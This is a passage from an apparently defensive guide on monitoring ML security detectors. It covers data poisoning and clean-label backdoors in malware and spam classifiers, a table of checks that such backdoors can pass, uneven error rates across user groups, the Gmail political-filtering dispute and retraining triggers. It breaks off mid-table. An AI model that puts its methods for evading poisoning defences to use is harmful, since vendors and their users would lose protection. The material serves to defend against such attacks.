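*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a good malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Vendors often get these from shared threat feeds, which collect files that anyone can upload, including attackers. Attackers can't easily choose the labels, which usually come from several antivirus engines, but they can upload harmless programs containing an unusual pattern, which the engines will correctly label as harmless. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning.

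User reports give attackers more control, because each report is a label. A criminal who controls many mailboxes can mark spam as "not spam" or mark a competitor's newsletter as spam.

Analyst verdicts are harder to influence, but each one has more effect on the tool. An attacker could take over an analyst's account, or trigger the same false alarm so often that analysts start closing that kind of alert without investigating. If a triage agent stores feedback as lessons, one bad lesson can affect many later verdicts.

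Automatic labelling can spread errors. If a vendor labels files by counting other companies' verdicts, a mistake by two or three of those companies can end up in the vendor's training data. A detector trained on its own predictions can also reinforce its mistakes.

A self-adjusting baseline learns what is normal without labels, from recent activity that may include an attacker's. NIST describes a version of this problem in factories and power plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to miss the real attack later.

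### How a baseline can follow an attacker

Suppose an account normally downloads 200 megabytes a day, and a tool raises an alert if the day's downloads are more than 10% above the previous day's. Someone using the account to steal data increases the downloads by 5% a day. The tool never raises an alert, but daily downloads pass 400 megabytes on day 15 and reach about 860 on day 30.

The table compares three baselines, all with a 10% tolerance.

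| Baseline | Response to 5% daily growth | Fastest steady growth without an alert | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | No alert | Just under 10% a day | About 7 days |
| Average of the previous seven days | Alert on day 3 | About 2.4% a day | About 29 days |
| Fixed period before the growth began | Alert on day 2 | None | Never |

A longer moving average slows the attacker down but doesn't stop them. Only the fixed baseline limits the total increase, but it becomes outdated. For example, an employee who moves to a job with larger files will exceed it every day. The team has to renew the baseline from time to time, and should do so only after someone has explained the increase. Otherwise the new baseline will include the attacker's downloads.

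Comparing the account with its peers can help too. A new project is a likely explanation if the whole department's downloads have doubled, but if only one account's have, an analyst should find out why.

### General damage, protection for one attack, and backdoors

Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything is called availability poisoning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. The attack used spam full of words that also appear in ordinary email. These messages were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked legitimate messages.

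NIST says that ordinary measures such as precision and detection rate usually reveal this kind of poisoning because it does so much damage. A fall in the detection rate can still go unnoticed for a while if labels arrive late.

Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on a few chosen items and is much harder to notice. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 malicious files, of which 20 belong to the family an attacker wants to protect. If the model starts missing all 20, the measured detection rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. An attacker can also use targeted poisoning to block chosen items, such as specific emails to a victim, as Nelson and colleagues showed.

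A backdoor may not affect the measured detection rate, because a test set collected before the attack probably contains no malware with the attacker's pattern.

### Checking who supplied the data and how it was labelled

To check for contributor concentration, the team counts how much of the new data comes from each account, network address or customer. Suppose an email provider receives 50,000 "not spam" reports a day, 1,000 of them from the 100 most active accounts. If those accounts send 20,000 reports one day, the provider should investigate before training on those reports. It can also limit the damage in advance by accepting at most ten reports per account, so that 100 accounts can never contribute more than 1,000. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) recommends a limit of this kind, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user.

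A limit per account does little against an attacker with a million accounts. The provider then has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, for example by voting on the same messages within minutes of one another.

Analysts can also look for conflicts between sources of labels. Suppose a separate link checker normally flags 1% of the messages that users report as "not spam", and one week it flags 20%. Either the reports are false or the link checker has become too strict. When Microsoft's filter blocked messages with Adobe links, for instance, users would have been right to report them as "not spam". A surge in such reports can therefore indicate poisoning or a faulty filter, and analysts need to read a sample of the messages to tell which.

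The team can also track how many stored items change label. If about 40 of its malicious files are relabelled as harmless in a typical week, that number would usually vary by about six through chance alone. A week with 150 changes needs an explanation, especially if most of the files belong to one malware family. Engines often change a verdict and reverse it a day later, so it makes sense to wait a few days before treating a change as real.

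Provenance records make all these checks possible. For each training item, the team records who submitted it, when and how it arrived, who or what labelled it, and which versions of the model were trained on it. If a contributor later turns out to be malicious, the team can remove all of that contributor's data and retrain. Without these records, it might have to discard months of data.

### Measuring what a new batch does to the model

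Reject on negative impact is a method for testing new training data by its effect on accuracy. NIST credits it to Nelson and colleagues, whose version tests one message at a time. For a batch of data, it works as follows:

1. The team trains a model on data it trusts and measures the accuracy on a separate trusted test set.
2. It adds the new batch and trains the model again.
3. It measures the accuracy on the same test set.
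4. If accuracy has fallen by more than it does when the team adds a clean batch of the same size, the team leaves the new batch out and examines it.

Testing 600,000 files one at a time would require 600,000 training runs. Testing in batches takes fewer runs, but a few poisoned files may have little effect among thousands of good ones. The method can also reject data that the model needs. For example, a batch full of a new type of malware may slightly lower accuracy on older files, even though leaving the batch out would make the detector worse in use.

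A related approach is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare their results. If the poisoned files are concentrated in one part, the results of the model trained on it will differ from the others. NIST cites work that used this kind of comparison, with voting among the models, to clean data for network anomaly detection. The approach won't help much if the poisoned files are spread evenly across the parts.

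### Looking for clusters inside the model

A neural network converts each file into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, before classifying it. Files that the model treats similarly have similar representations. To look for a backdoor, the team takes all the training files with the same label and groups them by representation. Harmless programs vary widely, so a small, tight group might consist of files that share an attacker's pattern. It might also consist of versions of the same printer driver, so an analyst has to check what the files have in common.

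Severi and colleagues tested three methods of finding poisoned files. Some of their models were not neural networks, so they compared files by the 32 features that mattered most to the model instead of by internal representations. Density clustering looks for tight groups of files. Spectral signatures score each file by how far it lies along the main direction in which the files vary, and remove the highest-scoring 15%. An isolation forest looks for files that are rare and easy to separate from the rest.

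Each training set contained 600,000 Windows files, half of them harmless, and 6,000 of the harmless files carried the attacker's pattern. The table shows results for a model built from decision trees. The "effective" attack let the most malware through, and the "disguised" attack used a pattern that resembled ordinary harmless programs.

| Method | Effective attack: poisoned files found | Other harmless files removed | Disguised attack: poisoned files found | Other harmless files removed |
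|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest found every poisoned file from the effective attack, but it also wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless files. It worked only because the researchers had narrowed the data to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. No method worked well on the disguised attack.

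However, the disguise made the attack weaker. The model caught only 56% of the malware carrying the pattern after the effective attack, but 83% after the disguised one, so it would have stopped most of the attacker's files.

### Why a backdoor passes most checks

The table shows why a clean-label backdoor, made from files that really are harmless, can get past each check.

| Check | Why the backdoor can pass |
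|---|---|
| Contributor concentration | The files may come from many accounts |
| Conflict between label sources | The files are harmless, so the sources agree |
| Sudden label changes | No label has to change |
| Accuracy after adding the batch | Ordinary files score as they did before |
| Clustering | The pattern may resemble ordinary software |
| Provenance records | They show where a file came from, but not why someone submitted it |

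Severi and colleagues found that a backdoor can leave a model's results on ordinary files almost unchanged. In their most favourable test for the attacker, 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, reduced detection of malware containing the backdoor's trigger pattern to less than 3%. Accuracy on ordinary files and the false-positive rate each changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a team monitoring either figure would not have noticed the attack.

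In that test, the attacker could set features to values that might break a real program. When the researchers limited the attacker to 17 features that they could edit in working files, the attacks were weaker, as the 56% and 83% figures show. They also tested an attacker who used the disguised pattern, had a fifth of the training data and worked from a different type of model. Detection of the marked malware fell by about 11% when 1% of the training set was poisoned and by about 40% when 4% was.

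The researchers also checked whether their changes would affect the labels. They ran marked programs in a sandbox and scanned them with two commercial antivirus engines. None of the successfully marked harmless programs became suspicious, so comparing labels from different sources would not have revealed the poisoning. Malware was harder to alter, and only 61–66% of the successfully marked malicious files still worked as malware.

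If a commercial vendor trains on 100 million files, an attacker would have to get a million poisoned files into the training set to reach 1%. This is one reason to check whether a few contributors supplied a large share of the files, even though a careful attacker could evade that check.

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) first tested whether MNTD, a newer method, could detect the backdoor that Severi and colleagues had designed. MNTD trains a second model to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. It scored 0.919, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A score of 0.919 means it would rank a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 92% of the time.

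Yang and colleagues then designed a backdoor that was harder to find. They reasoned that malware authors have reason to protect only their own programs, so the backdoor works only if the chosen pattern appears together with features that one author's programs already share. If another criminal copies the pattern, the model should still flag the file.

The researchers tested this on 149,534 Android apps, about a tenth of them malware. The backdoor protected the chosen malware and had much less effect on other malware. It also got past MNTD and three other defences, including one that clusters internal representations. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a single pattern that makes any file look harmless, but the researchers designed their pattern to protect only one author's malware. When they built the pattern into real apps, the backdoor became slightly easier to detect, but MNTD still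 missed it.

Both studies were done in a laboratory, and neither involved poisoning a vendor's live product. They still show that a clean result from these checks is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

The team has a better chance of noticing the backdoor when an attacker uses it. Malware that gets past the model still has to do something harmful, so a behavioural check may flag it. The team can also keep a version of the model from before the suspect data arrived and use it to rescore malware that the current version missed. If the older version detects a whole family that the current version misses, the training data added in between is worth inspecting closely. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the pattern may also lower the file's score on a clean model, and ordinary retraining changes some verdicts.

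### When the drift test learns from the same data

Many detectors now work alongside a drift test that decides which files to send to analysts. An attacker may be able to poison both, because both learn from the same supply of files.

For example, suppose a tool sends files with a credibility below 0.05 to an analyst. A file that the model classifies as harmless has a credibility of 20/1,000, or 0.02, so an analyst checks it. If 40 very unusual harmless files are then added to the reference set, the first file's credibility rises to 60/1,040, or about 0.058, and the tool accepts the model's classification. The 40 files were correctly labelled and may not have affected the model itself.

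*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied malware classifiers and drift tests working together. It found that evasion and poisoning attacks designed for classifiers work differently against drift tests, which have a different purpose and use different techniques. A vendor therefore has to test the two together, because one may fail against an attack that the other resists.

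Attackers could also exploit the way drift tests choose files for labelling. Saul and colleagues note that developers often choose the new samples using methods that look for unusual files. Making a file unusual might therefore help an attacker get it into the training set. Experts would still label the file correctly, but that would not stop a clean-label attack, which relies on correctly labelled files.

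### What attackers have done to real systems

Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, reported in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that criminals try to poison deployed detectors, since it comes from the company that received the reports. But Bursztein calls them attempts and gives no figures for any extra spam that got through, so the account doesn't show that they worked.

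Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham*, analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where criminals were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. By clustering accounts, they identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised. They say the false votes caused the provider to label spam as legitimate, which let the senders continue for longer.

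This is stronger evidence of an effect than the Gmail case, although the number of accounts doesn't measure how much extra spam people received. The study reports a false-positive rate of 0.17%. That is low, but at that rate a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring a suspected account's votes would therefore be safer than closing the account.

In the third case, described in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was 74–98% similar, and they all had the same compile time (when the program was built). The researchers concluded that somebody had used a tool to generate variants of a single file. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several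 vendors started classifying them as the ransomware.

A check for bursts of similar files could have found these samples before they reached a training set. Comparing the vendors' labels would have been less useful, because several vendors made the same mistake. Running the samples in a sandbox might have helped, because any that failed to run would have shown no encryption.

MITRE lists the case as an incident and says that the variants poisoned the data used to identify this ransomware. It doesn't identify the person responsible or report a measured effect on any vendor's model. The person's purpose is also unclear. Teaching a model that broken files are ransomware would be an odd way to help real ransomware evade detection, though it might cause false alarms or make the model rely on irrelevant features. The person may have been testing the tool.

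Publicly confirmed poisonings of deployed defence tools are therefore very rare. The webmail study is the clearest of these three cases, and none of them has a published measurement of how much a detector's accuracy fell. A similar gap between research and practice existed when Nelson and colleagues published their attack on SpamBayes. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) compared their attack to one that researchers had described in 2004 and said he hadn't seen spammers using the earlier one.

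Attackers may rarely poison training data or feedback, because changing a file until it evades detection is quicker and doesn't depend on a vendor's next update. But a successful backdoor would look like a handful of missed attacks, and a vendor that discovered one would have little reason to announce it. The public record is therefore better evidence about crude attacks on user feedback, which leave millions of votes behind, than about carefully targeted attacks.

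## Finding errors that fall unevenly on some users

A detector can be accurate on average and still work badly for some users. Suppose 95% of a company's email is in English and 5% in Portuguese, and its filter catches 95% of the English phishing but only 50% of the Portuguese. If phishing is equally common in both languages, the overall detection rate is still about 93%.

### How the differences arise

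The simplest cause of these uneven errors is training data that doesn't represent all of the tool's users, as with the two regional malware detectors that Ceschin and colleagues described.

Retraining the filter on labels taken from its own decisions can then widen the gap. Suppose 1,000 phishing emails arrive in English and 1,000 in Portuguese, and the filter catches 900 of the English ones and 500 of the Portuguese ones. If only the caught emails are labelled as attacks, the next version learns from almost twice as many English attacks as Portuguese ones. If the developer also labels every email the filter let through as harmless, the training data will include 500 mislabelled Portuguese attacks, compared with 100 English ones.

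A model can also learn a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies malware in the training data for reasons unrelated to harm. In Kaya and colleagues' sandbox traces, for example, a Chinese browser appeared only alongside malware, so a detector trained on those traces might penalise harmless programs on the computers of people who use that browser.

Behavioural baselines can wrongly flag people whose habits are unusual but legitimate. If a nurse works permanent nights in a department that mostly works days, a tool that compares her sign-ins with her own history will soon classify them as normal, but one that compares them with her colleagues' sign-ins may not. Assistive software can also look suspicious. A screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind users, has to read the contents of other programs' windows, as some spyware does. These examples illustrate how errors could arise but don't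 indicate how common they are.

Researchers also use "bias" for faults in their own experiments. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found widespread mistakes in design and testing. Its own experiments showed that individual mistakes can produce unrealistic results. Such a mistake makes a published accuracy figure wrong even if the tool treats everyone alike, while a sound experiment may correctly find that a detector works badly for one group. Using data from only one region can cause both problems, since the detector may work poorly elsewhere and the published figure may be too high for those places.

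### Comparing two groups

Suppose analysts examine 10,000 harmless emails in each of two languages and find that the filter wrongly flagged 20 in one language and 60 in the other. The false-positive rates are 0.2% and 0.6%, a ratio of 3. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the analysts can calculate a two-proportion z-score:

z = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

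where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of emails, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined, here 0.4%. The result is about 4.5. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The size of the gap is less certain, since the data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If 45 of the 60 false alerts are copies of one school newsletter, the filter made only 16 separate mistakes in that language, which may be fewer than in the other language. Counting distinct messages as well as total false alerts would show this.

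Even a real gap may have little to do with language. For example, most of the Portuguese emails may come from small firms that haven't set up standard email identity checks. The analysts can test this by comparing Portuguese and English emails from similar senders. If the gap disappears, the filter's treatment of small firms is probably what needs to change, although Portuguese readers lose just as much mail whatever the cause.

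### Small groups, many groups and missing records

With only 500 emails in each language, the same rates would produce one false alert in one language and three in the other. The ratio would still be 3, but the z-score would be about 1, so chance could easily explain the difference. The analysts would need about 4,000 harmless emails in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference at these rates.

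Detection rates are harder to compare because attacks are rare. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, 10,000 emails in each language contain about ten attacks. If a filter caught nine of ten in one language and seven of ten in the other, the difference would have a z-score of only about 1.1, even if analysts knew about every miss. Seeded tests can help by supplying more attacks. If the filter caught 180 of 200 imitation attacks in one language and 140 of 200 in the other, the z-score would be 5. The imitations have to be equally convincing in both languages, or the difference may reflect translation quality.

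Checking many groups produces false findings, just as running many drift tests does. Forty languages form 780 pairs, so tests at the 5% level would flag about 39 pairs by chance. The same correction, dividing the 5% by 780, raises the required z-score from about 2 to about 4. The gap in the example would still exceed that threshold.

The team often doesn't know which group a user belongs to. It might guess a user's language from mailbox settings or sign-in country, but wrong guesses make the groups' error rates look more alike than they are. If two groups of equal size have actual false-positive rates of 0.2% and 0.6%, and the team puts 20% of each in the wrong group, the measured rates become 0.28% and 0.52%, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9.

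Asking people directly puts their privacy at risk. A record of which employees use screen readers is close to a list of employees with impaired sight, and an attacker or a manager could misuse it. The team can avoid keeping one by testing the software on its own computers. For differences that depend on real people's habits, it could ask for volunteers and keep only totals, though the volunteers may not be typical.

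### Why equal false alarms can mean unequal protection

Groups of users may face different attacks. For example, warehouse staff might mostly receive crude mass phishing, while finance staff receive carefully written messages that imitate suppliers. If the two groups' ordinary emails get similar scores, one threshold gives both groups the same false-positive rate.

| Group | Threshold | Harmless emails flagged | Attacks caught |
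|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.80 | 0.2% | 95% |
| Finance | 0.80 | 0.2% | 70% |
| Finance | 0.60 | 1% | 95% |

The company can set the finance threshold to equalise either false alarms or detection, but not both. With this model, it could equalise both only by deliberately making the filter worse for the warehouse. Which difference is more acceptable depends on how much harm each type of error does. A company that loses more from one fraudulent payment than from a year of delayed invoices might reasonably accept the extra false alarms in finance.

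Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, also depends on how common attacks are, so a team that compares groups by precision alone may mistake a difference in attack rates for a fault in the filter. If a filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate emails in both groups, about 83% of alerts are real in a group where one email in 100 is an attack, but only about 32% are real where one in 1,000 is.

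### Political email in the 2020 US election

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo filtered emails from political campaigns. They opened 102 new accounts, 34 on each service, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails from July to November 2020.

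They left 22 accounts on each service untouched. They used the other 12 to test three kinds of user behaviour, with four accounts for each: reading every email, moving everything in the inbox to the spam folder, and moving everything in the spam folder to the inbox. The table shows the share of emails that the services marked as spam.

| Service | User behaviour | Democratic emails | Republican emails |
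|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | None | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Gmail | Moved inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Gmail | Moved spam to inbox | 0% | 5.3% |
| Outlook | None | 95.8% | 75.4% |

Yahoo also filtered Democratic emails more heavily, by 14.2 percentage points. Reading the emails made little difference on any service. Moving them from spam to the inbox almost closed the gap on Gmail but slightly widened it on Outlook and Yahoo, which barely responded.

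The choice of measure affects which service looks most uneven. Republican emails were about eight times as likely as Democratic ones to be marked as spam by Gmail, a gap of more than 50 percentage points. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) incorrectly reported that Gmail was more than 50% more likely to mark a Republican email as spam. But Outlook looks more uneven than Gmail if you count the emails that reached the inbox. Republican emails were almost six times as likely as Democratic ones to reach an Outlook inbox, while Democratic emails were almost three times as likely as Republican ones to reach a Gmail inbox.

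Iqbal and colleagues then checked whether differences in the emails explained the gap. Using ten properties, such as length, capital letters and number of links, they estimated how likely each email was to come from the party whose mail the service filtered more. They paired Democratic and Republican emails with similar estimates and compared only the paired emails. They repeated the comparison using words associated with particular topics. The gap on Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points throughout, which suggests that these properties explain only part of it.

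The study therefore gives good evidence that the services treated the parties' emails differently in new accounts. It is weaker evidence that party affiliation caused the difference, because the researchers couldn't match senders by reputation or by how often other users had complained about them. The researchers had no reason to think that any service had tried to influence voters. One of the researchers, Muhammad Shahzad, repeated this after Republicans cited the study as proof of deliberate bias, according to MediaPost.

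Whether filtering these emails was an error is also debatable. The accounts had subscribed to the campaigns, which is a good reason to count the emails as wanted. But Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and the accounts had no real users to ask. The age, ethnicity and gender the researchers assigned to the accounts made no difference to filtering. This was a limited test of demographic bias, because the new accounts had none of the habits that might distinguish real groups of users.

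### Google's explanation

Google told Axios that political affiliation had no bearing on Gmail's filtering and that the study didn't adequately account for users' past behaviour. It objected in more detail when Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). According to the FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023), Google pointed out that the study used only 34 Gmail accounts, that the parties' emails were not identical, and that the researchers hadn't examined whether senders had authenticated their mail or how other users had flagged it.

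The small number of accounts is a weaker objection than the missing information about senders, which could explain the gap without any political preference in the filter. The 22 untouched Gmail accounts gave similar results, and more accounts would have received much the same emails from the same campaigns.

Even if complaints from other users explain the gap, people who wanted the emails can still miss them. If many people report a campaign's emails because they never signed up for them, the filter may also hide those emails from supporters who did.

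The FEC dismissed the complaint because it accepted that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons, so the filtering was not an illegal campaign contribution. That decision didn't require the FEC to find that the filter treated the parties equally. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the FEC also said the study "appears to demonstrate a disparate impact".

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

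In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering in Gmail could break consumer-protection law. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), cited press reports, complaints and existing litigation, but no new measurements. It did not announce an investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters* reports Google's reply that its filters apply equally regardless of ideology.

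Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported another explanation, which is that the sending practices of WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, hurt its reputation. Spam researchers keep "spamtraps", which are email addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything, so mail sent to them suggests that the sender bought or harvested addresses. In the last week of July 2025, one company's spamtraps received almost four times as many emails from WinRed as from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. SURBL, which runs a widely used blocklist, said its data showed the same pattern. These figures make the explanation plausible, but they don't account for how much email each platform sent. If WinRed sent almost four times as much email in total, both platforms could have sent the same share of their email to spamtraps.

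A later study from the universities of Iowa and Alabama estimated that Gmail's filtering cost Republicans $117 million in donations during two periods of 2025. The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026) says delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using SURBL's list of suspect links in September 2025. If so, the immediate cause may have been that outside list rather than anything Gmail's model had learned about politics. Google disputes the study's methods, and even The Blaze, a conservative outlet, acknowledges that the research doesn't establish political bias.

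The courts did not decide whether Gmail's filter was biased either. The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail diverted its emails for a short period each month from February to September of that year. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The court found, among other things, that the RNC lacked the necessary relationship with Google because it was not a Gmail user.

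Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) suggests that Republican emails may have triggered the filter because they resembled spam. It also quotes the RNC's argument that its spam rate was within Google's suggested limits. That rate is relevant evidence, but a low complaint rate is hard to interpret when a sender's mail goes to spam, because people are unlikely to report messages they never see.

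In August 2026 Google announced a programme to help political senders reach Gmail inboxes, starting on 8 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports that campaigns must register their sending domains and keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3%. Some Democrats feared that the programme would help committees that raise money but spend little of it on campaigns. Mailgun's *Verified, not invited* argues that it hardly lets senders bypass the filter, since it mostly requires what good senders already do. The programme may reduce wrongly filtered campaign mail, but its results can't show why the parties' emails fared differently in 2020, because it changes which emails get through.

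### Phishing filters, account lockouts and insider-threat tools

The political-email figures don't apply to other tools, because fundraising mail is not phishing and losing a newsletter is less serious than losing access to an account. An organisation that hasn't compared error rates between groups doesn't know how large any bias in its tools is. For a phishing filter, seeded tests in each language are a practical first step.

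For account lockouts, the operator can count how many locked-out people later prove that they own the account, and compare the results by country, working hours or VPN use. This count misses owners who give up on regaining access. If night-shift workers can't reach the help desk until morning, they may appeal less often, and wrongful lockouts among them may look correct.

Insider-threat tools, which look for employees who misuse their access, are the hardest to check. Outside researchers can't easily create test employees the way they can open test email accounts. The employer's labels may also be misleading, because investigators mostly examine the people whom the tool flags. Suppose a company has 1,000 day workers and 1,000 night workers, and 20 people in each group break its data rules. If the tool leads investigators to check 50 day workers and 200 night workers, and it does no better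 than chance within each group, they will find about one offender on days and four on nights. Night workers will then appear four times as likely to break the rules, and a model trained on those records may flag even more of them. Checking a random sample of each group would correct the error, but it would mean investigating employees whom nobody suspects.

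## Deciding when to retrain

When monitoring shows that a detector has become less accurate, for everyone or for one group of users, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. This is expensive because analysts have to label new examples and engineers have to test and release the new version. The new version may also make mistakes the old one didn't. A retraining trigger is the rule for deciding when to retrain.

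### Schedules, measured errors and drift alarms

The simplest trigger is a schedule, such as releasing a new version on the first Monday of each month. Everyone knows when the work is coming, and false alarms can't trigger it. But the team has to do the same work even when little has changed, and if attacks change the day after a release, customers wait about four weeks for a model trained on the new attacks.

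An error-based trigger starts retraining when the measured error passes a limit. It responds to a real loss of accuracy, but only as fast as reliable labels arrive.

A drift-based trigger starts retraining when a drift test raises an alarm, without waiting for labels. Starting earlier only partly helps, because the new model still has to learn from labelled examples of the new data, which take just as long to obtain.

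*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) simulated an error-based trigger for a system that collects and analyses security logs, retraining the model when its F1 score fell below 0.90. The first model, trained on three kinds of web attack, scored 0.905. It scored 0.465 on three kinds it had not been trained on, which triggered retraining. The table shows the results on a final mix of all the attacks.

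| Training data | F1 score on all attacks |
|---|---|
| Original data only (no retrain) | 0.596 |
| New data only | 0.695 |
| Original and new data together | 0.811 |

Training on both sets of data more than doubled the gain. One kind of attack made up 93% of the new data, so a more varied sample might have helped further. But even the best score was below 0.90, so the same rule would have triggered another retrain immediately, with no new data. An error-based trigger needs a limit that the model can realistically meet, or a minimum gap between retrains.

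### Catching a small, steady rise in errors

A limit on a single week's error rate is hard to set well. If it is close to the normal rate, chance will often push the figure over it. If it is far above, a small but lasting rise may never reach it. The cumulative-sum rule avoids this problem by adding up the excess from week to week:

S = max(0, previous S + observed error − baseline − allowance).

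The baseline is the normal error rate, and the allowance is a small rise the team is willing to ignore. S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of good weeks can't push S low enough to hide later bad ones. The team raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, *h*.

Suppose a detector normally misses 5% of attacks, the allowance is one percentage point and *h* is four points. If the miss rate rises to 8%, each week adds 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 points. S is 2 after the first week, 4 after the second and 6 after the third, so the alarm comes in week 3. If labels take four weeks to arrive, the first week's miss rate isn't available until week 5, so the alarm comes in week 7. Using seeded test results would avoid this wait.

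Real counts vary by chance, which matters most when they are small. If the team knows the outcome of only 50 attacks a week, one extra miss raises that week's miss rate by two percentage points. The rule would then raise a false alarm about once every 15 weeks if the true miss rate stayed at 5%. With 200 attacks a week, it would do so about once every two and a half years. A team with few labels could raise *h* to get fewer false alarms, but real alarms would also come later.

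The allowance also makes small rises in the miss rate harder to detect. A rise from 5% to 6% means a fifth more attacks get through, but S has no steady tendency to grow, so the alarm may take a long time to come.

### Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of waiting

A simple cost model can help a team choose a schedule. Suppose the losses from a detector's mistakes are lowest just after a retrain, and the weekly loss then grows by an amount *a* each week. If the team retrains every *T* weeks, the extra loss averages *aT*/2 a week. If each retrain costs *C*, retraining costs *C*/*T* a week. The total is smallest when the two amounts are equal, which gives

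*T* = √(2*C*/*a*).

If a retrain costs $20,000 and the weekly loss grows by $2,500 a week, the best interval is √16, or four weeks.

| Interval | Retraining, per week | Extra losses, per week | Total, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 4 weeks | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 8 weeks | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |

Few teams can say what a missed attack costs, but the square root in the model reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If the weekly loss really grew by $10,000 a week, the best interval would be two weeks, at a total cost of $20,000 a week. A team that retrained every four weeks because its estimate of that growth was four times too low would pay $25,000 a week, only a quarter more.

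Label delay raises the total cost but doesn't change the best retraining interval. If the newest reliable labels are four weeks old, every new model starts about four weeks out of date. In the example, this delay adds $10,000 a week whatever the schedule, so the team might gain more by getting labels sooner than by retraining more often.

The model also assumes that accuracy declines steadily, which would be wrong if attacks changed suddenly. Other methods drop this assumption. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares the cost of retraining with the expected loss from continuing to use a model trained on old data, which it calls the staleness cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast how accurate the current model and possible new ones would be in later periods, then retrain only if the forecast saving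 justifies the expense. Their method had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets. The seven included electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, but no malware or network attacks.

In the electricity data, the best decision depended heavily on the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues calculated what a team with perfect knowledge of the future would do. That team would retrain between five and six times on average if a retrain cost as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong, and never if it cost as much as getting 90% wrong. A common drift test called ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a stream of data, led to the same number of retrains in both cases, about one, because cost is not one of its inputs.

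### Two studies that appear to disagree

Two preprints from August 2026 reach different conclusions about whether drift tests are worth using as triggers.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies: never retraining, retraining on every batch of new samples, and retraining only when a drift test raised an alarm. The researchers used about 23,000 samples from five families of Android malware. They sorted each family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50. In each experiment, they trained a model to distinguish one family from another, using the first 30 samples of a batch for training and the other 20 for testing. The 400 experiments covered 20 pairings of families, four types of model and three drift tests.

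One of the drift tests was maximum mean discrepancy, the comparison of whole items described earlier. Another grouped the samples into clusters and checked whether the clusters became more or less distinct. The third, a one-class support vector machine, learned the region containing most of a batch's samples, then checked whether the proportion of samples outside it changed. The table gives the average results for a small neural network, which was the most accurate type of model when retrained on every batch. The drift test results are for a middle setting among those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and number of retrains.

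| Policy | Accuracy | Retrains avoided |
|---|---|---|
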